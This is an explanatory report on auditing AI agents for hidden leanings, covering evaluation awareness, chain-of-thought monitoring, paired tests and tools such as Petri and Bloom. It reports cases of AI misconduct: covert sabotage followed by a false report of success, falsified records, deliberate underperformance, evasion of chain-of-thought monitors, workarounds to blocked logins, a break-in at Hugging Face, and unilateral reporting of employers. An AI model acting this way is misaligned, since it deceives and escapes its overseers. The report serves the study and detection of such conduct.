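| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

An auditor would have learned more about a model by measuring other models than by asking the model itself. This is less surprising where all models behave alike, because there is little model-specific behaviour for a self-report to capture. But in three of the tests, one on demographic bias and two on agents following policy, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and self-reports still correlated with behaviour at only −0.11, 0.01 and 0.08.

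Models also erred in their own favour, estimating their rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below their estimates for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that lets respondents admit to something without revealing which item they are admitting to, but it did not help. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its estimates of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the estimates partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

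A self-report can be wrong even if nobody trained the model to mislead, because the model can answer questions about itself from general descriptions of AI assistants in its training text. A developer could also fine-tune an agent to deny a preference. The statement "I have no preferred supplier" therefore does not distinguish an even-handed agent from one that cannot report its preference or one trained to deny it.

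Suppose the manager again thinks the agent is as likely to have a lean as to be even-handed. If even-handed agents always deny a lean and leaning agents deny it 95% of the time, a denial lowers the probability of a lean from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or 48.7%. If leaning agents always deny it, the probability stays at 50%. The 95% is invented, but auditors can measure real confession rates by planting tendencies in agents and asking about them. An admission would be stronger evidence than a denial, provided that even-handed agents rarely admit to a lean they don't have.

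### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A chain of thought can reveal things that the agent leaves out of its report to its principal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project whose next experiment it had objected to. The agent wrote in its reasoning that open resistance would fail and that it should intervene subtly. It secretly made the experiment ineffective, then reported a routine success. Here the reasoning matched the action and was good evidence of what the agent was doing.

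Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers need to identify something the model registers internally and check whether the text mentions it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the difference between a test and an ordinary conversation. It applies a *probe*, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to six open models. At its best layer in each model, the probe scored a random test question as more test-like than a random real user's message over 70% of the time.

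Heidari and colleagues then had each model answer 1,000 questions from an honesty test, three times each, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the responses showed any awareness of a test. Depending on the model, 93.9 to 99.8% showed none. A stronger internal signal did not make a mention noticeably more likely. The correlation between the two was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was lower than for a random direction in the model's activity. The models may not have concealed anything, since the probe may have responded to the style of the questions, which a model has no particular reason to remark on. But an auditor cannot infer that a model registered nothing just because it did not mention a test.

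Motives are even harder to read. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines o3 during its training at OpenAI. When the model misbehaved in tests, its reasoning did not directly reveal why. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading or overseeing it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2% at a late stage of training to 0.7% in the released version, and reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had stopped writing about oversight.

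Later models may make this kind of reading less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated, when GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026, that the model's *monitorability* was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

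OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, and it judges Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Part of the public concern was about Astra's *looped* design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

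The decline also makes one favorable result for Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of coding work inside the company in which Astra drew about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misconduct. OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, so if Astra writes less there that incriminates it, that may account for some of the drop. It probably does not account for all of it, because Astra also did better in a test of how agents respond to a barrier such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

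### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's capability to tell a test from real use and its propensity to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and act on the answer. The three common ways to measure awareness can give quite different results.

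The simplest way to look for suspicion of a test is to count how often a model writes that it suspects one. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, and OpenAI reported that o3 sometimes wrote such remarks and that they affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of alignment tests in which o3 voiced this suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6% over a period of capabilities training that included no alignment tests. In 2026, Apollo Research found such remarks in 43% of samples from a preliminary version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. In the simulation with the sabotaged experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of 20 runs, while models from other companies did so in at most two.

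A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the rate of stated suspicion is only a lower limit on how often the model recognises tests. The fall from 43% to 16% could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often.

A second method is to show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, with up to five questions about each. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one (0.5 is chance). Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's closed family scored highest. The researchers treat these scores as upper limits on how well the models recognize tests unprompted, since a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do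 so on its own. This assumes the models answer honestly.

The choice of material also affects the score. Every judge rated conversations written by the same Claude model as the most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in judgements. Using a fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

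Probes, the third method, don't depend on the agent remarking that it is being tested or answering honestly when asked, but they require white-box access. They can also detect the format of a question rather than the agent's recognition of a test. Heidari and colleagues found the distinction between tests and real use even in base Olmo models, which had not been fine-tuned as assistants, and found that fine-tuning made it clearer.

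### Which way recognition biases a measurement

An assistant that gets better at recognising tests can appear to behave better even if its conduct in real use has not changed. Suppose an assistant flatters users in 10% of conversations when it takes them to be real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of test conversations, the auditor will measure a flattery rate of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate will fall by almost half, to 3.6%, although both versions flatter in 10% of real conversations.

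Experiments support a bias in this direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that reducing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness decreased it. But the bias can also run the other way. A model might behave worse when it recognises a simulation, because nothing in it has real consequences. Or it might recognise a test but misjudge what is rewarded, and so follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it did not, which is too small a difference to interpret.

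How recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour therefore probably depends on what the test seems to reward. Tests for flattery or favouritism have an obviously good answer, so recognising one should usually make an agent look better than it is. The effect is less clear in a prisoner's dilemma played for points, because a model might think the expected answer is either cooperation or the textbook solution.

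Recognizing a test may matter less for the purchasing agent. If its 52% share for supplier A comes from how often A's name appeared in training text, the agent may have no usable information about this bias, so it could hardly report it or correct for it. But two identical quotes with the names swapped look like a bias test, so an agent whose system prompt tells it to prefer A could easily ignore that instruction during the test.

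### Public and off-the-record answers

An agent's answers can also depend on who will read them, whether or not it suspects a test. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to submit a research paper now or wait. One copy had a role in which open disagreement could be risky, such as a junior researcher talking to a senior colleague. In each of five rounds, that copy first gave an answer that the prompt described as confidential, then one that its partner would see. Nobody told the agents to agree, persuade or win.

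Across ten models and 750 runs, the confidential and public decisions differed in 2.8% of cases when the prompt described only the roles. The figure was 39.9% when the prompt added a reason to keep the partner happy, such as a past favour or a coming grant application. A longer prompt does not explain the increase, because the figure was only 0.5% when the extra background supported the agent's own position. The invitation to speak off the record does not explain it by itself either, because every condition included it.

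How often the answers diverged depended on the model and on small changes in the story. With a past relationship at stake, they diverged in 92% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60% for GPT-5.4 and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, they diverged in 30.7% of cases when the prompt mentioned a past relationship and never when it mentioned a future one.

In some confidential answers, agents gave the relationship as their reason. In a scenario about a promotion, one agent wrote that it had backed the committee publicly partly to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues rightly do not treat such answers as the model's true opinion, because a model that imitates how a junior colleague would talk in each setting would produce the same pattern. The effect on the advice a principal receives is the same either way.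 If the purchasing agent's stored memory shows that the manager is fond of supplier A, its recommendation in a meeting may differ from the one it gives an auditor. An auditor would have to vary the audience to detect the difference.

### Making a test more like real use

One countermeasure is to make scenarios more realistic, with plausible files, colleagues and message histories. Lynch and colleagues did this and chose their main examples from runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but they say these steps are far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. They also searched for scenarios that produced misconduct, so their misconduct rates do not estimate how often it occurs in real use. Ten of the 12 models never covertly sabotaged the experiment, but 20 runs per model are too few to show that they never would.

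Replaying real conversations removes the need to invent a scenario. In the OpenAI simulations by Williams and colleagues, a new model writes the next reply in an old conversation. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in these simulations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of conversations, though the resulting forecasts of a model's behavior are weaker. The replayed conversations aren't entirely neutral, because the earlier replies come from another model. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, judges' scores still depended on the original author about as much as before. Because Williams and colleagues generate only one reply per conversation, their method can also miss influence that builds up over many exchanges.

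An auditor could also test the purchasing agent inside the manufacturer's real system, with its system prompt, catalogue and order history, and stop each order just before payment. This removes many of the cues that reveal a simulation, but giving an agent access to real resources is risky. Suppliers may spend time on quotes for goods nobody will buy, and an agent can cause much more serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes stricter controls on training and evaluation that OpenAI introduced afterwards.

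An auditor with white-box access can try *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. The aim here is to make the model act as if it were deployed. Several experiments cited in *EvalDetectBench* found that changing patterns related to awareness of being tested altered safety-relevant behaviour, but the control is still crude. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models, pushing them towards the "test" side increased mentions of testing. Pushing them the other way did not consistently reduce those mentions, partly because they were already rare. Some settings made one model return empty answers.

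Steering could also change the tendency the auditor wants to measure, so the auditor should compare its effect with that of random patterns of the same strength. Outside auditors often lack the access for any of this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they need it because evaluation awareness increasingly affects black-box tests. Training a model to stop suspecting tests would be riskier than steering it during an audit because, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn, the training may only make the suspicion harder to detect.

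### Measuring the gap between test and use

Tests still have some value, because auditors can measure how far behaviour in a test differs from behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave before looking at the real traffic set aside for checking them, then applied the same graders to that traffic. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. If the simulated environment had been perfectly faithful, the largest error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

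Auditors can correct for a known gap between an agent's behaviour in tests and in use only if that gap stays stable. Stated suspicion differed so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that a correction based on one model may not suit the next. The method also needs graders that can recognise the behaviour in both settings, and it produces results only after people have begun to use the agent.

An auditor can compare the purchasing agent's choices in test and real orders without a grader. If the agent chose A in 50% of test orders and 52% of real ones, the auditor would need about 9,800 toss-up orders of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A manufacturer that makes 200 toss-up orders a year would take 49 years to collect enough real ones. A company that could see the orders of all 5,000 firms using the same model would have enough in about four days.

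## How behavioural audits search for a tendency

An auditor who cannot rely on an agent's account of itself has to infer its tendencies from its behaviour. Black-box access is enough for this because the auditor chooses the inputs. One approach is to change a single detail of a task and measure how the outputs change. Another is to have a second AI agent talk to the first and look for behaviour that nobody had thought to measure.

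### Changing one detail at a time

*Paired testing* compares two cases that are identical except for one attribute, such as a product's brand, an applicant's nationality or the user's stated politics. The auditor gives the agent both cases many times in random order. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the attribute caused the difference.

Suppose an auditor wants to test whether supplier A's name alone makes the purchasing agent more likely to order from it. The auditor writes two quotes for the same $100 bearing that differ only in the supplier's name. The task has four versions because A's name can go on either quote and A can be listed first or second. The auditor runs all four equally often and clears the agent's memory between runs.

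Suppose supplier A gets 58% of the orders when it is listed first and 46% when it is listed second. Its average share is 52%, so its name adds two points to an even 50% split. B gets the other 54% when B is listed first, so the first-listed supplier gets an average of (58 + 54) / 2 = 56%, which is six points above an even split. The agent therefore favours the first position more than it favours A. An auditor who always listed A first would have reported a 58% share and attributed all eight points above an even split to A's name.

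Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, express such a preference in money by raising the favoured product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. If the agent chooses product A 52% of the time at $100 and 44% at $101, linear interpolation puts the 50% point at $100.25. A's name is then worth 25 cents, or 0.25% of the price.

Measuring a preference by the price premium that cancels it is most useful when the preference is strong, because the share of choices cannot rise above 100%. Buecheler and colleagues showed GPT-4o product listings with added sentences that a seller might use. In six of their comparisons, the product with the added sentence won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the premium that cancelled its advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A claim that few items were left won 95% of choices, but a premium of only 1.6% cancelled its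 advantage. A listing that said nine in ten buyers keep the product won just 72% of choices against one that said one in ten returns it, but cancelling that advantage took a 22.3% premium. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures illustrate the method better than they describe current agents.

The premium also depends on how strongly the agent responds to price. If A's share fell only to 50% at $101, the same 52% lean would be worth a dollar. Buecheler and colleagues also offered each model two identical products at different prices, with no added sentence. When one cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive product 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. A large premium from Nova Micro may therefore show only that it responds weakly to price. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose whichever product was listed first about 97% of the time. Averaged over both orders,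 its choices would look evenly split, so auditors should check each order separately.

Paired tests can also detect a lean that depends on the user. The prompt in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a paper on brand bias in AI recommendations, has a slot for a description of the user above the two products and requires the answer to end with a fixed line naming the choice. An auditor could fill the slot with a sentence about the user's politics and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose product A gets 56% of orders from supporters of one party and 48% from an equally large group of supporters of the other. Its overall share is still 52%, and a test that left the slot empty could not reveal the difference between the groups.

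Auditors can rarely change one attribute without changing others. A name that suggests an applicant's nationality may also suggest an age or a social class, so the auditor needs several names for each nationality. Supplier A's name may also suggest something the quote leaves out, such as a reputation for quick repairs.

### What a large paired audit found

Real search results are seldom identical, which makes them harder to pair. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers and let them search the web. They then paired results that came from different websites but met the same requirements. A language model that could not see the source decided which requirements each result met, and it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. They showed the agent each list of results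 in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in every position.

Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas, and the sites were mostly the same across models. All 12 favoured Walmart, choosing its products 11 to 25 percentage points more often than those of an average site. Only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

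These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the median agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When both sites were neutral, it did so 19% of the time, which is a rough baseline for choices not influenced by the source.

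To test whether the source itself mattered, Song and colleagues swapped the web addresses and site names on otherwise unchanged items. In shopping, models chose items more often under a favoured label than under an avoided one. The gap ranged from 19.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 64.7 for Llama 4 Maverick. If every trial ends in exactly one choice, these two models chose the favoured label about 60% and 82% of the time, respectively. On the same scale, the purchasing agent's 52% would be a gap of 4 points. The effect was smaller for hotels (2.5 to 24.1 points) and papers (8.8 to 21.4).

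A label effect is not always arbitrary. When a request set a price limit and the listing gave no price, some agents explained that they chose the favoured site because it was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced choices of the favoured site in all five models Song and colleagues tested this way, by between 2.8 and 28.3 points. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so missing prices explain little of its preference. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore run the test with complete quotes, to see whether the name matters when it adds little information, and again with the incomplete quotes the agent receives in practice, to see how much business B actually loses.

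Most of the 12 models were small or cheap, so the leading models may behave differently. But in the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, which is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models improve. An earlier audit by Allouah and colleagues, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), found that the weight agents give to price and ratings varies widely between models and changes when models are upgraded. It proposes that developers or evaluators publish a profile of what each agent is sensitive to, instead of a ranking, because shopping has no single right answer.

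### Petri: using one AI agent to investigate another

Paired testing needs an attribute to vary. When auditors have only a general worry, they can instead use an AI *investigator agent* to question the model under audit (the *target model*) and report suspected problems. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool that does this.

The auditor starts by writing a *seed instruction*, a few sentences describing a situation to explore. For the purchasing agent, the auditor might ask the investigator to play a purchasing manager, make supplier A's quotes slightly worse with each order, and see whether the target keeps choosing A and how it explains its choices. The investigator writes a system prompt, invents tools such as a catalogue search, and sends the first message. When the target searches the catalogue, the investigator makes up the results. Anthropic also lets the investigator go back to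 an earlier point and try another approach, or write the beginning of the target's reply.

A third model acts as judge. It first picks out quotations from the conversation, which makes it less likely to invent evidence. It then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The auditor reads the conversations with the most worrying scores and revises the seed.

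The investigator can try very hard to produce the behaviour. *Petri Concepts*, a guide from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, gives a seed in which the investigator plays someone entering a manic episode and tries to win the target's support for destructive plans. The seed includes an instruction to go back and try again liberally. If the tenth attempt succeeds, the auditor learns that the target can encourage such a person, but not how often it would. Anthropic likewise warns that average scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since they depend on which seeds the auditor chose.

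Petri is therefore better at suggesting hypotheses than at settling them. In an early trial, Anthropic noticed that some target models reported their fictional employers to outsiders. It then varied the scenarios one factor at a time, much as in a paired test. Models did this more often when they worked alone towards a goal than when they answered to a person, and less often when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved. Some reported the company even when its only secret was that it dumped clean water into the sea, which suggests that they were partly responding to the scenario's resemblance to a story about wrongdoing.

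The investigator can distort the results too. Early versions asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, which tested whether the target would follow a suggestion. When playing users, investigators asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as people do and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. A target could learn to recognise this style.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update meant mainly to make audits more realistic. A separate model now checks each of the investigator's moves and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the original 111 seeds and added 70. On Claude models, the checker and the rewritten seeds together cut stated suspicion of a test by a median of 47.3%. But they also hid the opportunities for misconduct among more routine material, and some targets missed them, so misconduct may fall after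 such a change only because the target didn't notice the opportunities.

Giving the investigator real material also seems to make audits more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audit conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which targets cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly.

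With Petri 3.0, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs so that its results would not depend on an AI developer. This version separates the investigator's software from the target's, which makes each easier to replace. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an addition that runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, with the product's actual system prompt and tools. This makes the test more realistic, but the investigator no longer controls the prompt or the tools. Someone auditing a purchasing agent would still have to build the equivalent for the company's ordering software.

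### Bloom: measuring a behaviour that has a name

Once an auditor can name a behaviour, they can measure how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates this in four stages. The auditor supplies a description, for example "recommends a supplier more warmly than the quotes justify", and can add sample conversations. One model works out what the description means in practice. Another writes scenarios, each with a user, a setting and a system prompt. An investigator model then plays them out with the target model, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

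That share depends on which models do the auditing. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write 100 political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. An assistant that mirrors its users' politics could score differently on the two sets without any change in its behaviour. The choice of investigator also affects the score. In one test, the target was told to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. It scored about 1 point higher than an ordinary model when GPT-5 was the investigator, and about 6 points higher with other investigators.

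Gupta and colleagues caution against using Bloom when two cases must differ by exactly one word, because it writes new conversations on every run. It can use fixed prompts for single exchanges, but then the auditor is essentially running a paired test. They also consider it unsuitable for deciding whether an answer is objectively correct, because the judge may not be able to tell.

The newer version, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, turns the description into seed instructions and a scoring guide, then passes both to Petri's investigator and judge. It comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours, including flattery and political bias. The auditor can edit the scenarios before running them, and should probably check them for a political slant at that stage.

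### Bias in the judge

A judge can have social tendencies of its own. When Anthropic used five models as judges in Petri, GPT-5 rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, while mostly agreeing with them about other companies' models. Anthropic calls the evidence for such family bias slight. Another judge, o4-mini, tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying conversations. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically only 0.75 to 0.85.

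Comparing a judge's scores with human scores helps, but the value of the comparison depends on how the developers tuned the judge. In Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with human scores, 0.86 on 40 conversations. Gupta and colleagues point out that they had refined their instructions by correcting the mistakes of Claude models, so the comparison favoured Claude.

Using judges from several companies would reduce family bias, but not a bias they all share. If every judge scores one party's position as neutral, they will all score a target with the same lean as balanced. An auditor can run a paired test on the judge itself by giving it the same conversation with the parties swapped, or with a different company named as the target's developer. If the scores change, the auditor can use the difference to estimate how much the judge contributes to the result.

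### Drawing out what ordinary chat does not show

The surrounding program passes text to a chat model, with markers that show whose turn it is. The text normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Auditors who can edit the text can end it differently.

Auditors can write the start of the assistant's answer themselves, which is called *prefilling*. When asked whether it favours a supplier, the purchasing agent may give a stock answer about fairness. If its answer already begins "When quotes are equal, I usually order from", it will most likely continue with a supplier's name. The auditor can repeat this a few hundred times and count the names. However, the opening itself can produce an apparent preference, since almost any model would complete "I secretly prefer". Auditors should therefore give the same openings to a comparison model and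 treat only the difference between the two models' results as evidence.

Prefilling can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Anthropic used Petri to take a model's reasoning about a true-or-false question, change it to support the opposite conclusion, and put it back as the start of a new answer. The altered reasoning changed the models' answers less often on easier questions, which suggests that those answers depended less on written reasoning.

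A second option is to end the text with the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model writes what a user might say. Fine-tuning mostly shapes what a model writes as the assistant, so a model trained to be discreet in that role may be less discreet when it writes as the user. If the purchasing agent's imagined customers keep asking for A, its training examples may have contained many such requests, or A may just be well known enough that a plausible customer would ask for it.

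The auditor can also leave out the markers and give the model the beginning of an ordinary document, such as a purchasing report that breaks off before the supplier's name. This *plain text completion* avoids the assistant's manner, but the result may reflect what the training text contained about A rather than how the agent places orders. Like invented user messages, it gives the auditor a lead to follow up with a paired test. Some commercial services do not allow prefilling, and services that accept only chat messages do not allow plain text completion.

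An *auxiliary model* that supplies varied prompts needs no special access. It can rewrite one purchase request for hundreds of parts, companies, moods and languages, so a tendency that depends on the situation has more chances to appear. Anthropic found current models good at producing variations on a scenario but poor at inventing one from scratch. A large set of prompts can also lack variety. At a low diversity setting, Bloom's 50 scenarios consist of ten ideas plus four variations of each, so they cover far fewer than 50 distinct situations.

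### Placing the agent in a group

Agents increasingly work with other agents and people, and in these groups a tendency to press a view or give way may matter more than any single answer. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DecisionQE, a questionnaire designed to measure this tendency in advance. Its 70 items cover situations such as negotiation and public speaking. Each item has a more persuasive and a more compliant answer, and a model's score runs from 0 (always compliant) to 100 (always persuasive).

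All 12 models scored between 86.0 and 94.6, so the "compliant" models were only slightly less persuasive than the rest by this measure. Most of the people who took the questionnaire scored lower than the models. Language models had written 60 of the 70 questions, which may have made the questionnaire less varied.

He and colleagues then had models play Werewolf, an eight-player game in which two players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves eliminate someone each night, and each day all the players discuss whom to suspect and vote to expel someone. When roles were random, the models nearer the persuasive end won 40 to 51% of their games and those nearer the compliant end won 54 to 57%. Each model played only 72 games, so its win rate has a standard error of about 6 points, and much of this difference could be luck. When roles were assigned, persuasive models playing the werewolves won 2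 of 20 games in each of two set-ups, and compliant models playing them won 9 of 20 in each of two others. This fits He and colleagues' suggestion that a quiet, agreeable agent can hide a harmful goal more easily. But the players ranged from GPT-3.5 to much newer models, so the results may partly reflect skill.

Winning also doesn't prove influence, because a werewolf can survive either by changing the other players' minds or by going unnoticed. To measure who influences whom, an auditor would have to record each player's suspicions before and after every speech, then replay the game with a different model as the speaker. This should be feasible, since the software already keeps a table of each player's beliefs.

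*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring influence. One agent answers a question after reading the opinions of five others, and the experimenters tell some of those five to argue for a particular wrong answer. The drop in accuracy shows how much the group influenced the agent. Most models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but accuracy fell sharply once there were three. With all five misleading it, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Some deference is reasonable when five apparently independent advisers agree, so not all of this is a defect. A single misleading adviser also reduced accuracy more when it wrote more, which is harder to excuse.

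Ko and colleagues found that, in several tasks, advisers running on Qwen2.5 14B misled agents from the same Qwen family more than advisers running on GPT-4o did. A firm that builds its purchasing agent and reviewing agents on one model family might therefore get less independent advice than it expects. The study used older models, including GPT-4o, so the finding is worth checking on newer ones.

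The same design can measure an agent's influence on others. The auditor puts the purchasing agent on a simulated committee of five and replaces it with a neutral model in half of the runs. If committees choose A in 60% of runs with the agent and 50% without it, the agent raised the rate of choosing A by 10 percentage points. People can also sit on the committee, but this costs much more.

### Which method suits which tendency

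The methods differ most in how well they detect a tendency that is constant, one that depends on the user and one that appears only over many turns:

| Method | What the auditor gets | Constant | Depends on the user | Appears over many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired testing | The size of a lean | Very good, even for small leans | Good, if the right detail about the user varies | Poor with single requests |
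| Petri | Examples of behaviour | Poor for small leans | Fair | Good |
| Bloom | How often a named behaviour appears | Good, if a judge can see it in one conversation | Good, if the invented users vary enough | Good, if conversations are long enough |
| Prefilling, invented user turns and text completion | Leads to follow up | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Group tests | Effects on other participants | Fair | Fair | Good |

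Petri would be nearly useless for detecting the purchasing agent's 52% lean, because the lean can't be seen in any single order. It would do better with an agent that lies about why it chose A, since one conversation can be enough to expose the lie.

A bias can be harder to detect later in a conversation. When Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favour options linked to themselves, the bias tended to shrink after the first turn, because the models had a chance to reconsider. An auditor could test for this by running a scripted conversation in two versions, with the suppliers' names swapped, and asking the model to choose at the first, tenth and twentieth turns. The two conversations will no longer match exactly after the first reply, but any average difference between them still comes from the names.

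All the methods depend on what the auditor thinks to test. The auditor has to supply an attribute for a paired test, a seed for Petri or a description for Bloom. Song and colleagues partly avoided this by scoring every website that appeared often enough, with a statistical correction to limit false findings. They did not have to suspect Walmart or Expedia beforehand, but they still had to suspect that the source mattered. Anthropic recommends looking for ideas in real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues. For a purchasing agent, the losing suppliers are another good source of ideas. Supplier B cannot test the agent, but it knows which orders it lost and may have noticed what they had in common.

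## What can be read from a model's internal activity

A behavioural audit can find a tendency only if it appears in the outputs the auditor collects. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing each output.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called an *activation*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a 500-token prompt produces about 65 million numbers. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

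### Trait directions

The simplest such pattern is a *trait direction*. The auditor collects activations from replies that show a trait, such as flattery, and from replies to similar prompts that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. If flattering replies average (5, 5) and plain replies average (2, 1), then v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The auditor scores a new reply by *projecting* its activation on u, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The flattering average scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 and the plain average scores 2. A new reply at (4, 2) scores 4, slightly closer to plain than to flattering.

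This score shows only a correlation. If the flattering examples were also longer, v would partly measure length. The auditor can test for causation by changing the activation while the model runs. Adding half of v to (4, 2) gives (5.5, 4), which scores 6.5. Subtracting 4u instead gives (1.6, −1.2), which scores 0. If adding the direction makes replies more flattering, removing it makes them less so, and random directions of the same magnitude have neither effect, then the direction affects flattery. If adding it only makes the replies incoherent, the auditor learns very little.

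*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Runjin Chen and colleagues from the same year on *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits, and on using them to control those traits during fine-tuning. An auditor can also use these directions to flag training data before anyone trains on it. The auditor projects each training example and the model's own answer to the same prompt onto the direction, then compares the two scores. For a flattery direction, if the example scores 6.5 and the model's own answer scores 4, training on the example would probably make the model more flattering. The auditor can then read the highest-scoring examples instead of the whole file.

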